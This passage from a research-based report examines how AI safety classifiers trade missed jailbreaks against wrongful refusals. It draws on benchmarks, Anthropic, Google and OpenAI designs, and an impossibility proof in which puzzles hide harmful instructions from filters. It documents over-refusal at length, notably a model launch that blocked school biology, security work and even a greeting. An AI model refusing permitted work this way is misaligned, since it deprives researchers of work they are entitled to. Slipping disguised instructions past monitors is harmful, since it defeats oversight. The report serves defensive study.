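Other comparisons disagree about which classifiers are cautious. Young found two of the three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's family of guardrail models, far too permissive. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), by contrast, found Llama Guard the strictest of three detectors. Llama Guard wrongly rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, against three for GradSafe and one for JBShield, and it also rejected more attacks. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) describes Llama Guard as strong on safety at the expense of usefulness. Yet in *GuardrailAgent* (2026), Llama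 Guard 4 flagged 0.1% of a harmless set, compared with 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. These studies used different versions and different prompts, so a model that looks cautious in one test may not in another.

Some systems do well on both measures. GuardrailAgent flagged 1.6% of the same harmless set, fewer than OpenAI's service. When guarding one small chat model, it caught about 94% of attacks, compared with 72% for the best alternative, though its own developers ran that comparison. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) covers guardrails for AI systems that act in a physical setting. Attacks bypassed RoboSafe 7% of the time, compared with 22% for the runner-up. No guardrail came first on all five measures, which also included speed and completing safe tasks.

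Differences in scoring make it nearly impossible to pool such studies and plot attack success against false positives. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that one class of attack had a success rate of 96.0% when a program looked for certain keywords in the answers, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the same answers were harmful. Language models used as judges also sometimes refuse to read dangerous material. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that counting these refusals as failed attacks would have understated attack success by seven to nine percentage points for each defence. An error of that size matters less when the effect is large. In the same study, a guard model cut attack success from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference.

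### Benchmarks of wrongly refused prompts

False-positive rates should be highest on OR-Bench and XSTest, a similar benchmark, but those of dedicated classifiers can be surprisingly low. In the *HE-Guardrail* tests, Llama Guard rejected 22 of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, GradSafe two and JBShield none. *HE-Guardrail* attributes the lower counts for GradSafe and JBShield to more permissive rules, not to a better ability to tell the prompts apart, and a classifier that never flagged anything would get a perfect score.

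Models that reason about safety themselves can do much worse on wrong refusals. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) tests a method that inserts safety reminders into a model's reasoning. The score for wrong refusals on the harmless part of XSTest ranged from 19.2 to 29.0, depending on when the reminders appeared. A developer could reduce wrong refusals by changing that timing, but the model would be somewhat less safe.

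Neither benchmark is much use for estimating false positives among specialists. Sharma and colleagues tested chemistry separately. Their later classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam-style benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level one. The model alone refused 3.6% of ordinary users' chemistry questions from WildChat, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times their added refusal rate in ordinary traffic. Larger classifiers had fewer false positives on the chemistry benchmarks at the same level of robustness, so the researchers attribute much of the problem to the classifier's limited ability in chemistry.

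### One classifier at several thresholds

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a measured tradeoff curve. They ran detectors that look for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal computations against twelve families of published attacks, using the same detectors at different thresholds. Two of these detectors are MTK, which compares a prompt with stored harmless and malicious examples, and a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier trained on the model's internal activity.

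The researchers first set thresholds on real users' prompts, targeting false-positive rates of 1% and 5%, and then set another on a curated collection of instructions, targeting 5%. Real users' prompts scored higher than the curated ones, so the curated threshold's false-positive rate on real prompts was far above 5%. This calibration failure still provides a third point on the curve. Each cell below gives the average share of attacks caught, followed by the false-positive rate on real users' prompts.

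| Detector and guarded model | Target of 1% | Target of 5% | Target of 5%, set on curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK, Llama-2 | 12.5% at 1.4% | 57.0% at 5.4% | 96.5% at 23.6% |
| MTK, Llama-3 | 17.4% at 0.6% | 74.2% at 3.2% | 93.3% at 11.6% |
| Linear probe, Llama-2 | 36.3% at 1.2% | 70.5% at 4.0% | 95.4% at 19.8% |
| Linear probe, Llama-3 | 41.6% at 0.4% | 68.3% at 3.0% | 88.0% at 12.4% |

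Here only the threshold changes along each row, and recall rises with the false-positive rate. The gains are largest for the first few false positives. For MTK on Llama-2, recall rises by about 11 points for each added point of false positives between the first and second settings, and by about two between the second and third. Across all four internal detectors and four guarded models, average recall rises from about 20% at the 1% target to about 50% at the 5% target.

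A weak detector gains much less from the same increase in false positives. HiddenDetect caught under 1% of attacks on the model Mistral at the strict setting and 9% at the looser one. Detection can also change abruptly in ways the averages don't show. With MTK on Llama-2, the share of one attack family that the detector caught jumped from 11% to 100% when the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A developer who tested only at a 5% false-positive rate would think the detector nearly useless against that family, even though it caught all of those attacks at a slightly higher rate.

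Recall can also change greatly while the false-positive target stays the same. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of MTK's stored malicious examples with examples of the attack family it was missing. On Llama-3, this raised detection of that family from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change made results worse overall, and average detection of the other families fell from 47% to below 10%.

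These results come from small, older models. Flagging a prompt also didn't necessarily prevent harm, since many attacks would have failed to produce anything dangerous. When the researchers checked 40 answers that an automated judge had labeled harmful, only three contained information that someone could act on. The false-positive rates were measured on 500 prompts, so a rate of 1% means five prompts were wrongly flagged.

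*Reflex-Guard* (2026) found that lowering its classifier's threshold from 0.07 to 0.05 raised the share of one attack family it caught from none to 58%, and lowering it to 0.03 caught all of it. The highest score among 2,000 harmless prompts was 0.027, so even the lowest threshold added no false positives in this test. But those prompts came from AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions, and Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds set on tidy collections can stop several times more real users than intended.

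A threshold that suits real users can stop working well when the developer updates the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes this problem in classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% at an unchanged threshold, although the classifier ranked harmful and harmless prompts about as well as before. Resetting the threshold using harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target in the main set of tests. A high false-positive rate may therefore be an unintended result of an update rather than a safety margin the developer chose.

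The attackers in these threshold experiments never responded to being blocked. Anthropic's human testers did, but they never attacked the same classifier at two thresholds. The company came closest to such a comparison with the classifier it added after the Amazon report, but it didn't publish the increase in false positives. The evidence that a wider margin increases resistance to determined attackers still comes from comparing systems that also differ in other ways.

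## Can a better classifier replace a wider margin?

Disguised requests get past a classifier when they score in the same range as harmless ones. A wider margin stops more of them by blocking part of that range. The alternative is a classifier that still scores disguised requests well above harmless ones, so the developer doesn't have to block that range. The best-documented attempt to build one is Constitutional Classifiers++, which Cunningham and colleagues developed at Anthropic to stop requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They built it in steps and had people attack each version, so their results show roughly what each part contributed.

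The attackers tried to get answers to eight target questions. A language model graded each answer, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's. A universal jailbreak had to pass on all eight questions. Universal jailbreaks are rare, so the researchers compared versions by counting "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attacks that passed on more than five questions.

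| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Production traffic refused | Compute (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, with separate input and output classifiers | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system, with a probe | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

### Reading the request and the answer together

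In the 2025 design, the output classifier read the answer without the request. Some answers look harmless alone but are harmful as replies to a particular request, and attackers learned to exploit this. An exchange classifier reads the request and answer together. Replacing the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier cut both the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities and the number of refusals by about half.

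Moving a threshold can't produce that result, because it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. The exchange classifier had information that the old output classifier lacked, so it could separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones more accurately. It needed 50% more compute than the old pair.

The attacks that worked on the older design often made the model's answers worse. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's own summary of the research, reports that some of them lowered the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%. That fits the argument that disguising a request makes the answer less useful. But the loss varied a lot between attacks, and Anthropic expects attackers to find new ones that do less damage.

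### A first stage that never refuses

The exchange classifier used a lot of compute because it checked everything. In the two-stage version, called a cascade, a small classifier reads all the traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one, and only the larger one can refuse. The cascade used less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's compute, with almost no change in vulnerabilities or refusals.

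The final system is a cascade, so a false positive at the first stage leads to a second check rather than an immediate refusal. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the first stage flags about 5,500. The second stage clears about 99% of those, and the system refuses the remaining 50 or so. If the system refused everything the first stage flagged, users would see about 110 times as many refusals.

A developer can therefore give the first stage a very wide margin. Its false positives use some compute and may cause a short delay, but nearly all the affected users still get their answers. A narrow margin at the first stage would be dangerous, because the second stage never checks what the first lets through. If the first stage flags 99% of disguised harmful exchanges and the second recognizes 95% of those, the cascade catches about 94%. If a stricter threshold reduced the first stage's recall to 80%,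 the cascade could never catch more than 80%, even with a perfect second stage.

The first stage also makes harmful exchanges less rare among those the second stage checks. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful and the first stage catches it, one in 5,500 of the exchanges passed to the second stage is harmful. Harmful exchanges are still very rare at that point, so most of the final refusals may well be mistakes.

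The second stage also has a threshold, and users notice its effects, unlike those of the first. A cascade can check every doubtful exchange more carefully with little extra compute, but the developer still has to decide what to do with exchanges that remain doubtful, such as many requests from penetration testers.

### Reading the model's activations

The first stage of the final system is a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to score how likely the exchange is to be harmful. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate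 classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training the probe was hard because it has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two exchanges have the same harmless opening and only one later becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the opening, since the same words appear once with each label.

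The researchers fixed this by averaging the probe's scores over 16 tokens and giving more weight in training to tokens where the average was high. The weight is proportional to eᶻ, where z is the averaged score at a token, so a token with an average of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with an average of −3. The probe can treat the opening as harmless without much penalty, even if the exchange later turns harmful. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a heavy penalty, which is appropriate because a single flag stops the rest of the answer. Averaging also keeps one odd token from triggering the system.

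The researchers set the probe and two separate classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the ordinary conversations in WildChat. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe let through around 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the larger, which the researchers had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

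The researchers got their best results on these exchanges by averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier. Averaging two separate classifiers helped less, apparently because they tended to make the same mistakes. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifiers' scores, even though it was trained on similar data.

The worked model with bell-curve scores shows how much this independence could be worth. There, a single classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.135% catches 50% of disguised requests. Suppose a second classifier is equally accurate, the disguise lowers both scores by the same amount, and the system uses their average:

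- If the classifiers' random errors are independent, recall rises to about 89% at the same false-positive rate.
- If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, recall rises to about 68%.
- If the errors are identical, recall stays at 50%.

The single classifier would have to flag about 4% of harmless requests to reach about the same recall as the independent pair. In this model, a second classifier with independent errors therefore replaces most of the margin. But real errors are never fully independent, and the paper's results come from attacks that people wrote against other systems.

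### How strong was the final system?

The final system runs the probe on all traffic. When an exchange goes to the second stage, the Haiku-based classifier also scores it, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Running the separate classifier on only 5.5% of exchanges accounts for an 18-fold saving, and the rest presumably comes from using a classifier that needs less compute and running it more efficiently. Anthropic puts the added compute at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the original system.

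Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak. The final system had the lowest vulnerability rate of the four versions, but that rate is based on a single success. At the two-stage cascade's rate, a test of this size would find at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time, compared with about 12% at the 2025 design's rate. So the final system is probably harder to get past than the 2025 design, but the test doesn't show that it is better than the two-stage cascade.

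The researchers also changed the rules between tests. Red-teamers attacking the last two versions received sample questions with grading criteria, and the top prize rose to $35,000. Both changes should have helped the attackers. They also no longer had to spend credits on each query, which may have encouraged more casual attempts. That would lower the number of vulnerabilities per attempt even if the system were no stronger.

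But the refusal rate rose in the last step, from 0.036% to 0.050%, so part of the final system's extra resistance could have come from blocking more. Cunningham and colleagues also measured the earlier versions in their first week of deployment, but the final one over a month of shadow deployment, a trial run on live traffic alongside the existing safeguards.

Both kinds of error fell when the exchange classifier replaced the 2025 design, which is better evidence that accuracy can substitute for a margin. But those gains came in a field where Anthropic had already spent a year collecting attacks. Five months after publishing the research, the company still chose a wide margin for Fable 5, which came with new cybersecurity classifiers. Having good classifiers for weapons questions evidently didn't mean it had equally good ones for hacking, where a harmful request can look almost identical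 to routine work.

### Google's probes for cyberattacks

Google ran into the same difficulty when it built probes for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes Google now uses in its products. The paper's probes read only the user's prompt, so they lack the information that made Anthropic's exchange classifier more accurate.

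The first problem was the length of some prompts to Gemini, which can contain up to a million tokens, usually of code. A probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks placed in long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the harmful part. Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt avoids this dilution, but every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. One design of this kind missed no attacks in long prompts but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. For further tests, the researchers chose a design that scores windows of ten tokens and takes the highest score. It missed 3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

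The table compares that probe with one designed by AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better algorithms, and with two Gemini models that Kramár and colleagues prompted to act as classifiers. The disguised attacks are ones that another AI system rewrote.

| Classifier | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Plain attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
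|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 42.5% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1% | 5.4% | 9.7% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 33.9% |

All four classifiers were much more likely to flag a harmless security question than an ordinary coding prompt, and all missed at least a fifth of the disguised attacks. Using a far larger model didn't reliably help. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed nearly twice as many plain attacks as the chosen probe, even though the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The researchers conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

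They also tested a different kind of cascade from Anthropic's. The system allows a prompt if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and sends it to a language model only if the score is in between. The cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges mostly overlap. It cost roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash. However, if the probe gives a harmless prompt a very high score, the system flags it without a second check.

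Google's choice of threshold implies a very cautious system if harmful prompts are rare, even though the researchers gave the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate. These weights apply to rates, and harmless prompts are far more common. If one prompt in 100,000 is harmful, an extra percentage point of false positives affects about 100,000 times as many prompts as an extra point of misses. With only ten times the weight on false positives, one miss counts as much as about 10,000 false positives. The one-in-100,000 figure is an assumption, but any similar figure leads to the same conclusion.

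The same formula gives a false positive on a harmless security question only one twenty-fifth the weight of one on an ordinary prompt, and Kramár and colleagues call occasional mistakes of this kind acceptable. The data they used to set the thresholds contained no harmless security questions. In effect, Google's researchers also accepted a margin, and the resulting false positives fall mostly on security professionals.

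### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's published design for biology also has two stages, but the first sorts content by subject. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast classifier that decides whether content is related to biology. Biology-related content then goes to a second classifier that uses more compute. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with their own first stage, which looks for signs of a jailbreak.

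A subject filter makes a simple first stage, because deciding whether a text is about biology is much easier than deciding whether it is dangerous. It also gives the widest possible margin within the subject, since every biology question gets the second check. This has little effect on users as long as the first stage can't block anything. However, it uses more compute if many users ask about biology, and it misses harmful exchanges that don't look like biology.

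OpenAI seems to have kept the general approach. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes that model's safeguards as similar to those of earlier models in the series, with additional ones for cybersecurity. With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI also began to vary how cautious the main model is. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make the model refuse more dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

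This gives different users different margins. In principle, it is more efficient than one margin for everyone, because a doubtful request is more likely to be harmful if the user has already made several others. Its value depends on how accurately OpenAI flags people, and a security researcher whose ordinary work sets off the classifiers could face the broader refusals. OpenAI also reports that Astra resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and makes fewer unnecessary refusals, but the overview gives no rates for either claim.

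### Training the main model to suit the classifier

A developer can also change the answers the classifier judges instead of the classifier itself. Developers often train a model to avoid being filtered, but Ball and Haupt (2026) argue in *Don't Walk the Line* that this can make the whole system worse, because the model learns to write answers that score just below the threshold, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes.

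Their method, called boundary guidance, rewards the model for staying away from the threshold in either direction. If t is the classifier's score from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the reward for an answer is

R = u + |t − 0.5|,

where u is a separate score for helpfulness. A harmless answer earns more if it is clearly harmless. A harmful answer also earns more if it is clearly harmful, because the filter will then be more likely to catch it.

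Answers at the best threshold are the least valuable ones the system can produce, if blocking an answer becomes more worthwhile as its score rises and showing it becomes less worthwhile. At that threshold, the two options are equally good. Showing an answer with a lower score is at least as good as showing one at the threshold, and blocking an answer with a higher score is at least as good as blocking one at the threshold.

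Ball and Haupt tested this on four open models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, using a version of Llama Guard as the filter and GPT-4.1 as the judge. The average harmfulness score fell for all four. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it dropped from 0.19 to 0.04, while helpfulness stayed about the same. Helpfulness rose significantly for two models and didn't fall significantly for any.

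The method needs a good classifier. When the researchers trained the same Qwen model with ShieldGemma-2B, a smaller guardrail model, and left out the helpfulness score, helpfulness dropped from 2.99 to 2.10. The smallest model, trained without the helpfulness score, learned to refuse almost everything, which kept it far from the threshold. If a classifier assigns high confidence to its mistakes, the training could push the model towards answers that the classifier wrongly allows.

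Boundary guidance could reduce false positives from output classifiers, since the model can phrase harmless answers so they look harmless. It can't help when an input classifier blocks a request before the model writes anything. Ball and Haupt also limited answers to 96 tokens in training and used existing collections of jailbreaks, so nobody knows how well the method would resist people attacking the trained model. Rewarding clearly harmful answers is also risky, because a developer who later removed the filter might be left with a more dangerous model.

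### When the scores drift

Even an accurate classifier can lose its advantage after deployment, when users' questions change or an update to the main model shifts the classifier's scores. The developer usually won't notice right away, because nobody labels traffic as harmful or harmless in real time.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that doesn't need labels. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with a saved sample from normal operation. For every possible score, the test calculates the share of each sample at or below that score. The monitor raises an alarm if the largest difference between the two shares is too big.

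In 800 simulated runs, with four classifiers and five kinds of change, the monitor detected 86.8% of the changes without raising an alarm on a matching stream that hadn't changed. With 100 scores, it took about 40 prompts on average to detect a change. These changes were easy to detect because most replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones. On more varied traffic resembling real use, false alarms were 5.4 times as common until Leong recalibrated the monitor.

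A monitor like this is unlikely to detect attackers. If 5% of the latest 100 prompts came from an attack, the largest difference between the samples would grow by at most about 0.05, while two samples of 100 from identical traffic often differ by more than 0.1 by chance. In practice, harmful prompts are much rarer than 5%. The monitor is more useful for detecting broad changes in traffic or in the model, which could raise false positives for everyone. It detects a change in the classifier's scores but not whether the classifier has become less accurate, so someone still has to label a sample and reset the threshold.

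### What cryptography rules out

A mathematical result suggests that no improvement to filters that are separate from the model can make them completely reliable. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that there are language models that no efficient prompt filter can protect. They show how to construct, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, a model and a source of adversarial prompts that make it produce harmful answers. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish these adversarial prompts from the harmless ones.

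The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. Solving the best-known version, from 1996, means computing r^(2^t) mod n, the remainder when an enormous power of r is divided by n, where n is the product of two large primes. Without knowing the primes, the fastest known way is to start with r, then square and take the remainder t times in a row. Extra computers don't help because each step depends on the previous result. The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can use them to take a shortcut.

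In the proof, each adversarial prompt hides a harmful instruction inside a puzzle that the filter doesn't run long enough to solve. The model does, and it then follows the instruction. Because the filter can't distinguish adversarial prompts from harmless ones, it must flag nearly the same share of both at every threshold, so a safety margin would be useless.

Some of the theorem's assumptions fit real systems better than others:

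- **Time-lock puzzles exist.** Cryptographers think this is likely. The 1996 version would fail against a large quantum computer, but newer versions may not.
- **The filter is much faster than the model.** This is generally true, since a filter as expensive as the model would double the cost of every answer.
- **The filter can't read the model's internals.** This is true of separate classifiers, but not of probes.
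- **The model solves the puzzle and obeys the hidden instruction.** The researchers designed their model to do this and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived.

The last assumption is the weakest. The theorem shows that such a model could exist, but it doesn't show that Claude or Gemini is one. Ball and colleagues reply that attackers have exploited flaws that once seemed purely theoretical, citing a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum in which thieves took more than $60 million. They also prove stronger versions in which even a filter with much more computing time fails, but these require the model to share a secret key with the attacker or to have a public key that the attacker uses.

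Ball and colleagues' theorem about prompts does not rule out output classifiers, because a hidden instruction can still lead to an openly harmful answer. A separate theorem about answers describes a model whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But it defines harm so that recognizing it requires solving a puzzle too hard for the filter. Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. Instructions for a known chemical weapon are closer to that easy case, since an expert can usually identify them, while a business plan whose damage appears years later is closer to the hard one.

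*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to the main model's safety training. It considers training that makes harmful answers less likely but not impossible, combined with filters with limited computing power. This is roughly how developers protect their models today.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't make it safe. Their theorems show that such filters can't guarantee safety, but not how often a particular classifier will fail against real attackers, which depends on what those attackers can do and how the model responds. The conclusion does give developers a reason to use probes, which can access what the model has decoded from a disguised prompt. Even so, the probe Google chose for further tests missed more than 40% of disguised attacks.

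## What happens when a whole topic is blocked?

A developer that can't build a classifier to reliably separate harmful from harmless requests on a topic can block the whole topic. This stops nearly every request on it, whatever the user's purpose. The clearest recent case is the launch of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests, and a broad range of security requests, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

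Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says the fallback applies to "most requests related to biology and chemistry". Two months later, Anthropic wrote that it had intentionally launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked", which is closer to what outside testers found. Anthropic designed the security classifiers to be narrower, covering offensive work such as finding and exploiting software flaws but not every question about computer security.

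### Why Anthropic gave up on a narrow filter

Earlier Claude models had blocked only a small set of questions related to biological weapons. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said it doubted that this was still enough, because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky biological research and because its models had become better at real scientific work.

Anthropic's example involves adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. The company asked several models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic's strongest models outperformed specialised protein models, although it hadn't trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. A filter for weapons questions would probably miss a request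 to predict whether a modified shell will assemble, because the request needn't mention a weapon.

In the system card, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced actors if it had no safeguards. In August it cited a US intelligence assessment that, by Anthropic's summary, found that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

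These concerns are a reason to block advanced research, but not school biology such as natural selection, which a state weapons programme doesn't need an AI model to explain. Anthropic blocked the simple questions too because it didn't want to delay the release while it trained a more precise classifier. The launch announcement gives no separate argument for blocking chemistry, and its examples are all biological.

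### What the tests found

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* is the most detailed public test of the block, but it is small and anonymous. The testers gave Fable 5 the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and asked it to answer with only a letter. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 of the same questions. A program recorded whether each request produced an answer or an error, so nobody had to judge what counted as a refusal.

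| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included ones about natural selection in giraffes, what infrared spectroscopy reveals about organic molecules, and which senses depend on chemicals.

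The overall block rate of 36% (43 of 120 questions) depends on the mix of subjects, so it is weak evidence about Fable 5 in general. It would have been 100% with only biology questions and zero with only mathematics questions. The results for each subject are more informative but rest on few questions. If the classifier blocked 90% of all high-school biology questions, it would still block all 15 in a sample about one time in five. If it blocked 10% of computer-security questions, it would let all 15 through about as often.

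The classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, a result the test's write-up emphasizes, but the difference could be chance. If the true rates were equal, a gap of at least four questions in either direction would occur about one time in ten, given how many questions the classifier blocked overall. The safer reading is that the classifier showed no sign of treating school biology more leniently than virology, as one would expect from a topic-level block.

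The block also affected professional evaluators, who kept getting answers from another model when they tried to score Fable 5. The Batch collected their results. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before launch and saw it fall back to another model on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, the evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of tasks. The rates differ mainly because the tests contain different work, so neither can serve as the model's false-positive rate.

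The evidence on security is harder to reconcile. According to The Batch, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports only "a high rate of refusals, especially on bio and cyber-related questions". Yet all 15 computer-security questions in the unsigned test got through.

The kind of task may explain the difference. MMLU tests factual knowledge, while Terminal-Bench 2.1, one of the four benchmarks Vals AI lists as most affected, tests practical work at the command line. A classifier trained to detect attacks could allow a question about how encryption works and still stop a model from scanning a server. If so, the security block depended more on what the user was doing than on the subject, which made it less of a topic-level block than the one on biology.

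### What users reported

Security professionals began complaining within a day. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*, quoted IBM researcher Valentina Palmiotti as saying that the model rejected anything even tangentially related to security, including "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Matt Suiche, who works at a security start-up, said that asking for secure code was enough to get a user downgraded to the older model. Another researcher had the same trouble with a code review.

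These reports are anecdotes, and none of the three people published their full request, so readers can't tell whether the blog post contained working attack code or whether the same request would have failed a second time. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* cites two researchers' reports as apparent confirmation that Fable 5 blocks harmless work, but they are the same reports from Palmiotti and Suiche.

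Suiche suspected that the classifier simply looked for security vocabulary. The unsigned test is some evidence against that, since exam questions on computer security are full of such words and none of the questions triggered it. He also defended the company, saying it was better to block too many people at launch and relax the filter later than to block too few.

Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, found the word "cancer" flagged as a biosecurity risk. Mike Famulare of the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, filed a bug report saying that nearly every session on his account switched to Opus 4.8 at the first message, including one in which he had typed only "hello!".

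Famulare's report is better documented than the others. He noted that the session contained no code, files or use of other software, which gives Anthropic something to reproduce. The greeting is unlikely to be the cause, because the model would then have been unusable for everyone. Something else in his account or setup probably set off the classifier, but Claburn doesn't say what. A user in that position can't avoid the block by rewording a question.

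Other bug reports concerned a CV for a security job and software for managing a laboratory. Neither request was for scientific or hacking knowledge, but both contained the vocabulary of a blocked subject. An exam-style test would not have revealed these failures. But people rarely post about software that works, so we can't tell from complaints how common the failures were.

The anecdotes were harder to interpret because the warning didn't identify the topic. Users saw only that safety measures had flagged the message "for cybersecurity or biology topics", so a disease modeller who also writes code couldn't tell which classifier had stopped the work.

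Fortune covered a separate complaint from AI researchers about limits that Anthropic had placed on AI development work and at first hidden from users. Anthropic soon conceded part of the criticism. Claburn reports that a spokesperson acknowledged the safeguards were too strict and said the company was working to reduce false positives in biological research.

### How 95% of sessions can escape

Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. That figure can be true even if the model is useless to biologists, because most people rarely ask about biology.

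In a made-up example, 1,000 people, including 30 biologists, each have 20 sessions a month. The classifiers interrupt 90% of the biologists' sessions and 1% of everyone else's.

| | Sessions a month | Sessions with a fallback | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One biologist | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| One average user | 20 | 0.2 | 1% |
| All 30 biologists | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| All 970 other users | 19,400 | 194 | 1% |
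| Everyone | 20,000 | 734 | 3.7% |

The company could truthfully say that more than 96% of sessions had no fallback. The average user would see a fallback about once every five months, but a biologist would see one in nearly every session. Biologists make up 3% of users in this example and have 74% of interrupted sessions.

The average also improves if the users most affected by the classifier leave. If half of the biologists stop using the model, the share of sessions with a fallback drops from 3.7% to 2.4%, although the classifier hasn't changed. A developer who watched only this figure could wrongly conclude that the classifier had improved.

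Real benchmark scores show the same pattern. The Batch reports two versions of Vals AI's results, one in which Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused and one in which every refusal counted as a failure. The block is hardly noticeable in the company's overall index, where counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model fell from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 must therefore have correctly answered about 38% of the GPQA questions in Fable 5's place, so the classifiers blocked at least that many.

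Anthropic has published figures for one classifier that show how concentrated the burden is. Claburn quotes its estimate that the limits on AI development would affect about 0.03% of traffic, "concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations". If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all of the affected requests, the limits would affect at least 30% of their traffic. Organisations that build AI models probably send much more than average, which would lower that share. We can't make even this rough calculation for biology, because the launch announcement gives only the average across all sessions.

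### What the blocks cost

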